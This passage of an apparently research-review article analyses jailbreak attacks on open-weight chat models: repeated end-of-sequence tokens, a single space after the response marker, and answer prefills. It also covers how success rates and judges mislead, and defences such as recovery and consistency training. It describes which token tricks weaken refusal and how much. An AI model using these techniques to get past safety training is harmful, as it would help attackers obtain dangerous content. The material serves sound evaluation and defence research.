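| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 5% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0% | 1% |

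Three models account for most of the effect, and the other nine gained at most 11 points. Two Vicuna versions of the same size gained 71 and 2 points.

The two columns also differ in the number of attempts. Each plain request was tried once, while the right-hand column covers 19 versions of each request, which differed only in how many tokens followed it, and a request counted as a success if any version worked. If each version had an independent 0.6% chance of success, 19 of them would produce a rate of about 11%. Even Vicuna's 71% would need only about 6% per version. The real average rates per version are probably higher, since versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, but a fair control would have tried 19 versions of some other meaningless change. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a single additional token turned a success back into a refusal.

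Their tests with automated attacks are fairer, because the number of added tokens was fixed and the attack had the same budget with and without them. One attack searches for a suffix to the request by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that make an agreeing answer more probable. The end-of-sequence tokens raised its success rate by more than 30 points on both Llama 2 models, but by only 1.8 points on Vicuna v1.3, where it nearly always succeeded without them. Another attack, which rewrites role-play prompts, gained more than 20 points on Llama 2 7B and about 30 on Gemma 7B. On Llama 2 13B, the tokens alone hardly ever overcame refusal, but they helped the suffix attack do so considerably more often.

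Combining the repeated control tokens with more text did not always help. When the prompt also contained a phrase inviting agreement, the rates were 45% on Tulu 2 7B and 67% on Vicuna v1.5, both lower than with the tokens alone.

The published version of the study, *Mind the Inconspicuous* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), extends the tests to 16 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and to eight kinds of attack. It again reports significant increases, though all the models predate the open-weight models of 2026.

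### The shift towards the refusal boundary

Yu and colleagues think of refusal as the result of an internal classification. For a prompt x, they write

P(answer | x) = P(answer | x, acceptable) × P(acceptable | x) + P(answer | x, unacceptable) × P(unacceptable | x)

On this view, an attack succeeds by moving a harmful request across the boundary between the two classes. The formula doesn't explain why end-of-sequence tokens would move a request this way, so the claim that they do depends on measurements of the models' activations.

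The researchers had ChatGPT change a few words in each of 256 harmful requests to make it harmless, for example by asking how to prevent a crime instead of how to commit it. They then plotted the models' activations for both sets of requests in two dimensions. In the base versions of two small models, the harmful and harmless requests were mixed together, while in the chat versions they formed separate groups. Adding end-of-sequence tokens moved both groups towards the boundary between them. The movement was clear in Llama 2 7B and less so in Gemma 7B.

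But suppose harmful requests sit at −1, harmless ones at +1 and the end-of-sequence token exactly on the boundary at 0. Mixing the token into a harmful request could then move it towards the boundary, to −0.5 or −0.1, but never across it. Crossing would require something else, such as a second attack or a small peculiarity of the request. That would explain why the tokens helped machine-searched suffixes so much and why they worked so erratically on their own. It also implies that the tokens should make a model refuse some harmless requests, an effect that success rates on harmful requests don't measure.

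The plots cover only a couple of models, and two dimensions leave out most of the information in an activation. Unlike the experiments in which Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction, the plots don't show that the shift causes the model to comply. Research on other attacks offers some support, however. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) found evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the model's activations. A vector extracted from one class of jailbreak also helped counter quite different ones, so the different classes may share a mechanism.

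### Which tokens have the effect

Yu and colleagues ran the role-play attack on Gemma 2B with other repeated tokens in place of the end-of-sequence token, and none worked as well. The start-of-sequence token and the token that stands for text the tokenizer can't encode gave some improvement. The padding token, which fills short texts out to a common length, gave none. Common tokens such as the comma and "the", and rare ones that had hardly appeared in the model's training data, also gave no improvement and tended to lower the success rate.

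Repetition alone therefore can't explain the effect. Neither can unfamiliarity, since the rare tokens failed. Being a control token is not enough either, since the padding token also failed. Self-reinforcement is unlikely because the repeated text contains no compliant answer for the model to continue.

In the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues call the effect context segmentation. The name suggests that the tokens partly separate the request from what follows, much as Nasr and colleagues thought a long repetition might make a model ignore earlier text. This explanation fits the tokens that mark the start or end of a text, but not the token for unencodable text, which marks no boundary and still helped a little. The comparison covers only one model and one attack, so the ranking might differ for others.

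If the separation were complete, the model couldn't answer the request at all. The 2024 explanation for why answers stay on topic is that end-of-sequence tokens receive little attention and so don't distract from the request. Yu and colleagues found that these tokens had much lower attention values in Llama 2 7B than the tokens of a machine-searched suffix, but they looked at only one of the model's thousand or so attention heads.

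Other evidence also suggests that the identity of the tokens matters more than their number. In their study of forged turns, Zhan and colleagues kept the real control tokens and lengthened the prompt by splitting ordinary words into fragments. The extra tokens made almost no difference to the attack. However, that experiment measured whether a model followed an instruction planted in tool output, not whether it refused.

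### Filtering by services

A service can prevent typed text from being converted into real control tokens. In 2024, Yu and colleagues called this filtering a major limitation of their attack and cited a report that OpenAI removed one such token from text typed into ChatGPT's website. The developer of a closed model may also keep the model's end-of-sequence token secret.

By 2025, Yu and colleagues had a way to probe commercial APIs, and they report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen did not filter these tokens. The earlier report may still have been correct, since a website and an API can process text differently. Yu and colleagues conclude that the providers' models are similarly vulnerable, but the probe shows only that the tokens reach the model. Among the open-weight models, the gain from tokens that reached the model ranged from 1 to 71 points.

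Filtering was still inconsistent in September 2026. According to Zhan and colleagues, vLLM, a common program for running models on servers, passes markers inside tool output to the model as real control tokens. Configurations normally declare the end-of-sequence token special, so the usual tokenizer setting should still stop the attack described here, even where it misses the tokens that frame tool output.

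An attacker might get around a filter by replacing a control token with a similar ordinary one. A model represents each token as a learned vector. In Llama-3.1, Zhan and colleagues replaced the vector of a forged marker with that of the most similar ordinary token, and the attack worked again. Attackers who searched for such substitutes found them in three of four model families. It is unclear whether a substitute for the end-of-sequence token would weaken refusal. The ordinary tokens in the Gemma comparison failed, but they had not been chosen for their similarity to that token.

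How much filtering helps also depends on how the model uses the rest of the text. Qwen3-8B could still recognize a fake turn from its wording, but when Zhan and colleagues suppressed its reasoning, the benefit of encoding forged markers as ordinary fragments grew from 8 points to 50.

### A single space after the response marker

One stray character can be enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe accidentally leaving a space at the end of a chat template and noticing that the model began answering such requests. They then tested eight open-weight chat models on 100 requests from AdvBench.

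| Model | Normal template | Space at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

Because the space comes after the response marker, it is in effect a one-token prefill. The attack depended on this position. On Vicuna 7B, placing the space at the start of the template, before the user's text, or directly after it left the rate at 3%. Repeated end-of-sequence tokens at the end of the user's message had raised the same model's rate to 71%, so the two attacks probably work differently.

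Lin and colleagues trace the effect of the space to how tokenizers treat it. In English nearly every word follows a space, so tokenizers usually combine the space and the word into one token. A separate space token is unusual and appears in particular contexts. In a sample of 10,000 web texts, numbers were the tokens that followed it most often with every model's tokenizer the researchers used. A lone space therefore makes a number more likely as the next token, and a number at the start of an answer often begins a list. Chat models often comply by writing lists. Among 365,184 model answers in a public collection without refusals, about 27% contained the start of a numbered list.

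The models' answers fit this account. None began with a number under the normal template, but many did after the space. The space did not affect Llama 2, which normally generates a space as its first token, so the added space matches its usual output. To test whether training could produce this resistance, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Vicuna 7B on 1,000 ordinary instructions, one with a space before each answer and one without. The attack then succeeded on 23% of requests to the version trained with the space and 99% to the other.

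The list explanation is probably only partial. On MPT, the space raised the rate by 6 points, but single letters, which seldom precede numbers, almost always stopped it from refusing. A more general explanation may be that any unexpected token in this position makes the usual first word of a refusal less likely, and most of these models had little else to make them refuse, as Qi and colleagues' account of shallow alignment predicts.

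The success rates also call for some caution, because an answer counted as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Gibberish could therefore count as harmful, and characters other than the space produced it more often. In a manual check of 80 answers, the rule had classified 74 correctly. The space itself did little damage to ability; Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 38.7% to 36.3%.

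### Information reaching the last template tokens

The model computes the first word of its answer at the last token before it, so a change there can affect everything that follows. Lin and colleagues offer a mathematical illustration. When the final token has the vector s, the attention weight it places on an earlier token j is

exp(sᵀHxⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵀHxᵣ)

where xⱼ is the vector of token j, H is a matrix that the attention head has learned, and the sum runs over all tokens, including the final one. Suppose a few earlier tokens are critical for safety. The proof chooses s so that sᵀHx is zero for each of them, which makes their numerators equal to 1. It then scales s up until its score with itself, sᵀHs, is very large. The weight on any critical token is at most exp(−sᵀHs), which can be as close to zero as one likes.

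This shows how one token could in principle hide the harmful part of a request, but the proof assumes that H is positive definite, and the matrix of an ordinary attention head has too low a rank for that. The proof also finds a suitable vector without showing that any token in the vocabulary has such a vector.

Measurements on real models also point to the tokens around the response marker. *Any-Depth Alignment* found signs of harm there across model families including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traced the effect of machine-searched suffixes to information that attention carries from the suffix into the last template tokens. Suppressing this flow at least halved the attack's success. The suffix seems to work largely by dominating the information that reaches those tokens just before the model generates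 its first word.

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) compared a model's attention on a harmful request during an attack with its attention on the same request alone. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across attention heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the suffix search to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the drop came from the choice of tokens. The same pattern appeared in three other models and with other attacks, including many-shot prompts. Yu and colleagues propose the opposite for end-of-sequence tokens, which they think leave the model's attention on the request.

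### Attention sinks and refusal

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* finds that the tokens of machine-searched suffixes tend to become attention sinks, which change the model's activations along the refusal direction. The changes add up from layer to layer until the activations no longer point clearly towards refusal. Strengthening the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so an increase of 276% would take a success rate from 20% to about 75%, and a cut of 84% would take one from 50% to 8%. Because the researchers changed the sinks' influence directly, these results are stronger evidence of causation than the plots of shifted activations.

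Repeated control tokens could plausibly work the same way. Like a suffix, they sit at the end of the user's message, and the paper lists the start-of-sequence token and chat-template tokens among typical sinks. Their success when combined with machine-searched suffixes would make sense if both weakened the same signal.

Other results count against applying the sink explanation directly here. Punctuation marks are also typical sinks, but repeated commas and full stops did not help on Gemma 2B. The start-of-sequence token, the most typical sink, helped less than the end-of-sequence token. A short run of identical tokens may also fail to form sinks when it follows a request, because a single different token disrupted the sinks in Kiya and colleagues' test on Llama 3.2 3B.

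An adversarial suffix is found by searching for whatever makes the model agree, whereas the end-of-sequence token is the same for every request. Yu and colleagues' low attention values seem to conflict with an attention sink, but data from a single head isn't enough to decide. Strengthening and weakening attention to the repeated end-of-sequence tokens while tracking the refusal direction would directly test whether the two are connected.

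## How evaluations count a successful attack

An attack success rate depends on the attack and the model, but also on the requests, the judge, the number of tries, the sampling settings and the baseline that researchers choose. Each of these choices can change the rate considerably. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The new treatment could look better even if the two were equally good.

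### Fifty plain requests under three judges

In an October 2026 experiment, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*) sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests from AdvBench with no attack text. They sampled 100 answers to each request and counted the request as a success if any answer passed the judge. The table compares the results with those from their main test, in which the model answered each plain request once.

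| Judge | What counts as success | One answer | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | The answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | The classifier gives a risk score above 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | The answer doesn't refuse and is specific and convincing | 0% | 50% |

The 100% figure means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. After reading the answers, the researchers estimated that about 42% of the requests had received a harmful answer. They call this estimate informal because it relied on their subjective standard, but it largely agreed with the Qwen3 verdicts they checked.

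A separate scoring model chose one of the 100 answers to each request for the classifier to judge, whereas the Qwen3 judge scored all 100 and kept the highest score. The gap between 80% and 50% therefore reflects this difference in procedure as well as the two judges' standards.

Even the lowest estimate is far above the 0% from a single try. Llama 2 refused every request when asked once but apparently gave real help with around two fifths of them when asked enough times, which a test that asks each question only once would miss.

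### Refusal phrases and useful answers

Searching for refusal phrases takes little computation and gives consistent results, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, so it can be badly misleading. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, which ran eight attacks on three small models, one attack translated each request into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by the phrase search, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first by the phrase search and the classifier but last by the judge. On Vicuna 7B, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers examined only translated the request back into English.

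The phrase rule can also miss harmful answers, because a model may apologize and then help anyway. Another attack reworded requests using persuasion techniques and produced five answers per request. On Vicuna, the Qwen3-30B judge found at least one harmful answer to each of the 50 requests, but for four requests, every answer contained a listed refusal phrase. Qwen3-30B had also reworded the requests, so it was not an independent judge.

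The Qwen3 judge followed the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, which try to measure usefulness. The judge decides whether the answer refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2)/8

A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings. An answer with nothing relevant to the request counts as a refusal, so nonsense should also score 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which is above the study's threshold of 0.5. The equation in the thesis behind the study leaves out the rescaling from 1–5 to 0–1, so some borderline answers may have been scored differently.

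StrongREJECT instructs the judge to give the higher rating when in doubt and, for most requests, to ignore disclaimers. It also instructs the judge to consider errors when explaining its reasoning, but no rating directly measures accuracy, so a confident answer full of errors can still score well. This matters a good deal for technical instructions, which errors can make useless, but little for a threatening letter, where the text itself does the harm.

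Scoring usefulness is especially important for repetition attacks because they often produce nonsense. When ChatGPT stopped repeating a word, most of what it wrote was meaningless, and almost none of that text would contain a refusal phrase. A researcher who added a harmful request to the prompt and scored attacks only by the absence of refusal phrases could therefore count nearly every such response as a success. Lin and colleagues' tests of stray characters had the same weakness. Researchers need to report refusals, harmful answers and unusable output separately for these attacks.

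### How often judges are wrong

A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured both on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of 0.06 to 0.65.

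The share of answers a judge flags equals the true share times recall, divided by precision. If 40% of the answers were harmful, the classifier would flag about 47% at its measured precision and recall. A chat model with a precision of 0.9 would flag about 29% at the highest measured recall and 3% at the lowest.

The paper recommends correcting reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. In the example, it would lower the rate from 3% to 2.4%, although the true rate is 40%. A full correction also has to divide by recall, which requires people to label some of the answers that the judge marked harmless.

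Judges can also be much less accurate on answers from attacked models than on the answers their developers used to test them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models under several attacks. On average, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. The paper attributes this to garbled answers produced by attacks, differences in style between models, and topics such as subtle propaganda, which is harder to recognize than explicit violence.

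That result doesn't mean judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out nearly all plain refusals and kept the difficult cases. The main comparison also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Still, difficult cases like these determine whether a reported success is real. The labels recorded whether the model complied, not whether its information was correct.

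### Attempts and matched baselines

If each try has probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 115 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹¹⁵, or about 69%. An attack that gets 115 tries per request should therefore be compared with 115 tries of the plain request. If it were compared with a single try, an attack with no effect would appear to raise the success rate from 1% to 69%.

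Evaluations often compare attacks that had different numbers of tries. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, an attack that repeatedly rewrote each request had a 64% success rate on Vicuna, as scored by the Qwen3 judge, compared with 24% for the plain request. But the rewriting attack chose among five final versions, after up to 25 answers, while the plain request had one try. Five independent tries at 24% would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are much harder than others, but without testing the plain request with the same number of tries, it isn't clear that rewriting helped.

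The comparison is fairer for an attack that puts 20 invented exchanges before the request, because this attack and the plain request each had one try. The attack resembles a short version of many-shot jailbreaking. As scored by the Qwen3 judge, adding the exchanges raised the success rate on Vicuna from 24% to 44%, but the rate on Llama 2 stayed at 0%.

Changing the attacks' budgets can reverse their ranking. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack initially beat an attack that hides the request in layers of science fiction, by 64% to 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the fiction attack five tries instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The fiction attack then won by 66% to 16%. The number of answers alone doesn't explain the reversal, because the second change also removed four of the rewriting attack's five starting points.

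A judge's mistakes add up over many tries in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then 115 harmless answers give a 69% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false successes made up much of the apparent success of an attack that randomly changes characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions.

A matched number of tries removes this error only if the judge is equally accurate on both sets of answers. It may not be for repetition attacks, because the baseline answers are mostly clear refusals, which are easy to judge, while the attack may produce garbled text that a judge wrongly flags more often. Such mistakes could have inflated the results for the repeated control tokens that Yu and colleagues tested, since a request counted as a success if any of 19 versions worked. A false-alarm rate of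 1% per answer would by itself produce an apparent success rate of about 17%, which is more than the gain on nine of their 12 models. Nobody has measured the actual false-alarm rate for those answers, which would require people to read a sample from both the attack and its control.

### Rates for many openings and for prefills

Struppek and colleagues combined the results of 115 prefills per request into a best-kind rate and an any-kind rate. Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant v of kind a succeeds on request r and 0 if it fails, and let N be the number of requests. The two rates are

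best-kind rate = the largest value, over all kinds a, of (1/N) × Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

any-kind rate = (1/N) × Σᵣ maxₐ,ᵥ S(r, a, v)

The best-kind rate, which the paper calls the best-attack success rate, measures success when the same kind of opening is used for every request. The any-kind rate, or any-attack success rate, allows a different kind for each request. If one kind works on the first and second of four requests and another works on the second and third, the best-kind rate is 50% and the any-kind rate is 75%.

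Picking the best of 23 kinds after seeing the results also raises the measured success rate by chance. If 23 groups of plain requests all had a true success rate of 10%, the best group would typically score around 14% on a list of 179 requests. Struppek and colleagues allow for this by also picking the best of 23 groups for the baseline.

Another approach subtracts the baseline directly. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, define the prefill attack rate as

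P(comply | request, prefill) − P(comply | request)

This difference isolates the effect of the prefill, but it can hide how dangerous the model was without it. A model that complies with 90% of requests either way gets a rate of 0, the same as a model that never complies. A model that goes from 80% to 100% scores only 20 points. Evaluations should therefore report both probabilities beside the difference, as FAR.AI's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Gautam and colleagues used a judge that answered only "refused" or "complied", so their rate doesn't measure how useful the answers were.

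### What the test sets and public indexes cover

StrongREJECT and ClearHarm are lists of requests, so they test prefills or repetition only if researchers add those attacks. StrongREJECT covers a wider range of harms, including illegal goods and sexual content, while ClearHarm avoids ambiguous cases, which makes harmful answers easier to recognize. Struppek et al. and Gautam et al. both wrote prefills for ClearHarm. The choice of list can matter as much as the choice of attack. For example, DeepSeek-R1 answered far more direct requests from ClearHarm than from StrongREJECT. Duplicate requests can also distort a success rate by counting one weakness several times, so Nguyen et al. used a 50-request selection from AdvBench.

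The repetition probes in garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, use repetition but no harmful request. One prompts a model to keep repeating a word and checks whether it drifts into other text, as in Nasr and colleagues' attack. Another repeats selected tokens thousands of times to see whether the output becomes unstable. Neither uses a prefill. A model that fails either probe may leak training data or waste computing power, but the result doesn't show whether it would comply with a harmful request.

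*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on December 1. The index combines five evaluations and focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns. Its score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The testers access closed models through the model developers' own services and run open-weight models locally without outside safety filters.

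One of the five components is a version of *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a set of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for scoring the answer. According to Scale Labs, each prompt is also paired with a harmless one, and a panel of language models, rather than a keyword search, judges the answers. The attacks are in the prompt, so they don't test what happens when someone other than the model writes the start of the answer.

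Another component tests whether refusals hold up under what Artificial Analysis calls common adversarial techniques. That description doesn't mention prefills or repetition, and a good overall score isn't evidence of resistance to either. Closed models would be hard to compare on prefills anyway, since some providers no longer accept them. The risk taxonomy published with the index lists disclosure of training data, which word repetition caused in ChatGPT, but only as a risk for a future version to cover.

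Other public measures treat attempts differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. For chemical misuse, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chances would be about 44% and 13% over ten attempts, and over 99% and 80% over 115. Real attempts don't meet these conditions, and a provider may block an account before an attacker makes that many. But the calculation shows how a fourfold difference at one attempt can shrink greatly over many. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids fixing a number of attempts by estimating how much money an attacker would need to jailbreak a model reliably.

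### Sampling settings and output probabilities

The temperature setting controls how often a model's less likely tokens appear in its answers. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0, it always picks the most probable token. The next table applies this to a hypothetical model with two possible openings, a refusal at 98% and a compliant one at 2%.

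| Temperature | Complying start, one try | At least one in 115 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 59% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 7% | over 99.9% |

The model's parameters and original probabilities are the same in every row. Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which is the default in Ollama, a common program for running models at home. Their result therefore doesn't depend on an unusually high setting. A test at temperature zero would have missed most of the risk, no matter how many times they repeated it.

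Output probabilities can also show an attack's effect before any answer changes. Suppose added text raises the chance that an answer begins by complying from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold increase. If each of 50 requests is tried once, there is still a 61% chance that no answer begins by complying, and the reported success rate would probably be 0% both with and without the attack. In tests of many-shot prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers became steadily more probable while the success rate stayed near zero.

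For repetition attacks, the probabilities can show which openings become more likely as refusals become less likely. Suppose repeated text cuts the chance of a refusing start from 95% to 40% and raises the chance of a complying start only from 2% to 5%. The other 55% belongs to openings that neither refuse nor comply, many of which may lead to nonsense. A rule that counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success could give a success rate near 60%, although the model has become only slightly more likely to start helping.

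An average success rate can also hide large differences between requests. A 10% rate could mean that every request has a 10% chance, or that one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. Over 115 independent tries per request, the attack would succeed at least once on almost every request in the first case, but still on only 10% of them in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success for each of 100 requests by sampling repeatedly at different temperatures. The average barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances varied much more between requests as the temperature rose.

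Those chances come from counting judged answers, so a faulty judge would distort them too. Measuring token probabilities doesn't require a judge, but it does require access to the model's internals or a provider that reports the probabilities. It also covers only the words researchers choose to measure.

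## Defences and what they cost

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and check whether the model has become less capable. XSTest, a common over-refusal test, consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Most of the defences tested so far deal with prefills. Some providers reject prefills outright. Other methods train the model to refuse after a bad opening, correct its activations while it writes, or use a separate classifier to check the text.

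### Rejecting prefills at the interface

Anthropic's API has rejected prefills since the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that a request with a prefill returns an error on the later Claude Fable 5.1, and tells programmers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. The guide's entry doesn't explain why. Safety is a plausible reason, but Anthropic also rejects requests to this model that turn off its reasoning or force it to use a tool, so the change may be part of a wider reduction in programmers' control over how an answer begins.

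The restriction on prefills took a convenient tool away from programmers. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefills for skipping introductory remarks, enforcing data formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. The restriction also affected programs that weren't trying to steer the answer. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an update notice from the agent software maker Agno, conversations that happened to end with a message from the model had caused silent failures or malformed requests. Agno's software now adds a user message to the end of such conversations, including those with Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so the restriction isn't limited to Anthropic's own API.

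The recommended substitute is an instruction in the system prompt. It is less reliable for both honest programmers and attackers because the model can ignore it, as it can with prefix injection.

DeepSeek still accepts prefills, but rejecting them wouldn't have stopped the attacks FAR.AI made on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through ordinary messages. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the whole sequence, so interface rules can't protect it, and any remaining protection has to be in the model's parameters.

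### Training on answers that recover

To counter shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals, which they call safety recovery examples. For the cooking assistant whose developer has told it not to discuss desserts, an ordinary training example would pair a request for a cake recipe with a polite refusal. A recovery example puts the first few words of a recipe after the response marker, then breaks off and refuses, a pattern that ordinary training data almost never includes.

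Let x be a harmful request, h₁ to h_k the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r a refusal. Let x′ be a harmless request and y the original model's answer to it. The training minimizes

0.2 × average of −ln P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) + 0.8 × average of −ln P(y | x′)

The first term makes a refusal more likely after the bad opening. It counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the opening. The second term keeps ordinary answers close to what they were. The opening's length in tokens, k, is zero half the time, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100.

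Qi and colleagues further trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples. This cut its rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% with a five-token prefill, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a 40-token prefill. Other attacks also became less effective, though a suffix found by automated search still worked on 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests, down from 36.5%. On a test of ordinary instructions, judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

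Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, used the same training method on Llama 3 8B Instruct. After training, the rate of harmful answers to prefills of 10, 20 and 40 tokens fell from 69–82% to 0.6%. Both studies trained and tested on the beginnings of harmful answers. Struppek and colleagues had the most success with a different kind of opening, which imitated a system message or cited an invented publication.

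The retrained Llama 2 model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, so someone with access to its parameters can still undo the defence. The recovery examples don't cover harmful text inserted into the middle of a refusal, the kind of insertion Lyu and colleagues tested.

Recovery training had much larger side effects when Coalson and Hong (2026) tested it on five models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They used six attacks through the user's message and optimized three of them against each retrained model. The table shows the change from the original model to the retrained one. The last column is the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

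| Model | Harmful answers, average of six attacks | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

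The XSTest column covers only 50 requests per model, but drops of 42 to 72 points are far too large to be due to chance. The retrained models still answered at least 95% of ordinary instructions, which may be why Qi and colleagues' own check found so little damage. The harmless half of their training data came from everyday tasks, so it didn't train the model to distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

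On Gemma 2 9B, the training gave little protection, yet average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 67.5% to 51.4%. An attack that scrambles word order succeeded 82% of the time both before and after the training. The retrained model still depended on a single refusal direction. Coalson and Hong found that the attack almost eliminated activity along this direction. Restoring that activity reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

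### Matching the answer the model would have started

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered input as it would have responded to the original. Gautam and colleagues applied it to prefills in June 2026. They recorded the original model's probabilities for the first token of its answer without a prefill, then trained the model to give the same probabilities at every point in a harmful prefill. If "I", as in "I cannot", had a probability of 0.95 at the start of the response, the training moves its probability towards 0.95 after one token of the prefill, after two tokens, and so on.

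With p for the original probabilities and q_t for the retrained model's probabilities after t tokens of a k-token opening, the training minimizes

(1/k) × Σ D(p, q_t), summed over t from 0 to k − 1, plus 0.1 × the loss on a set of ordinary refusals

where D is the KL divergence. Unlike recovery training, the main term needs no written refusal, because the target is the model's own first reaction. That also limits what the method can achieve. If the original model would have complied with a request, the main term trains it to go on complying.

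The training paired each ClearHarm request with 23 openings of the kinds Struppek and colleagues had described. The test used 50 new pairs of requests and openings based on AdvBench. Before training, an opening raised compliance by 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 points on Gemma 3 27B. After training, it made no difference on either model, though 50 pairs are too few to rule out a true effect of a few points. The openings were new to the models but came from a fixed list, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who searched for openings that beat it.

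Llama's score on general knowledge questions fell from 59.4% to 58.6%. The prefill results don't include an over-refusal rate, which is an important gap given what happened with recovery training.

Three related methods, which match the model's internal activity instead of its predictions, failed against prefills when used alone. A prefill can't change what the model has already computed for the request, so a method that compares activity at the request's tokens has nothing to correct. One of the methods made Gemma more vulnerable, increasing the rise in compliance caused by prefills from 36 to 80 points.

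Gautam and colleagues also report that training Gemma against flattery, without using prefills, reduced the effect of prefills from 52 to 34 points. But prefills had a 36-point effect on the untrained model in the other test, so the benefit may be much smaller than it looks. The two tests seem to have used different requests, which could explain why the untrained model's results differed.

### Adding more ways to refuse

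Recovery training makes refusal reach further into the answer. Coalson and Hong's own method, fail-closed alignment (February 2026), instead gives the model several independent ways to refuse. They call ordinary alignment fail-open, because disabling one refusal direction is usually enough to make a model comply. Their training repeats three steps, ten times over:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
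2. Remove this direction and all the earlier ones from the activations at every layer and token. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span those directions, each activation h becomes h − QQᵀh.
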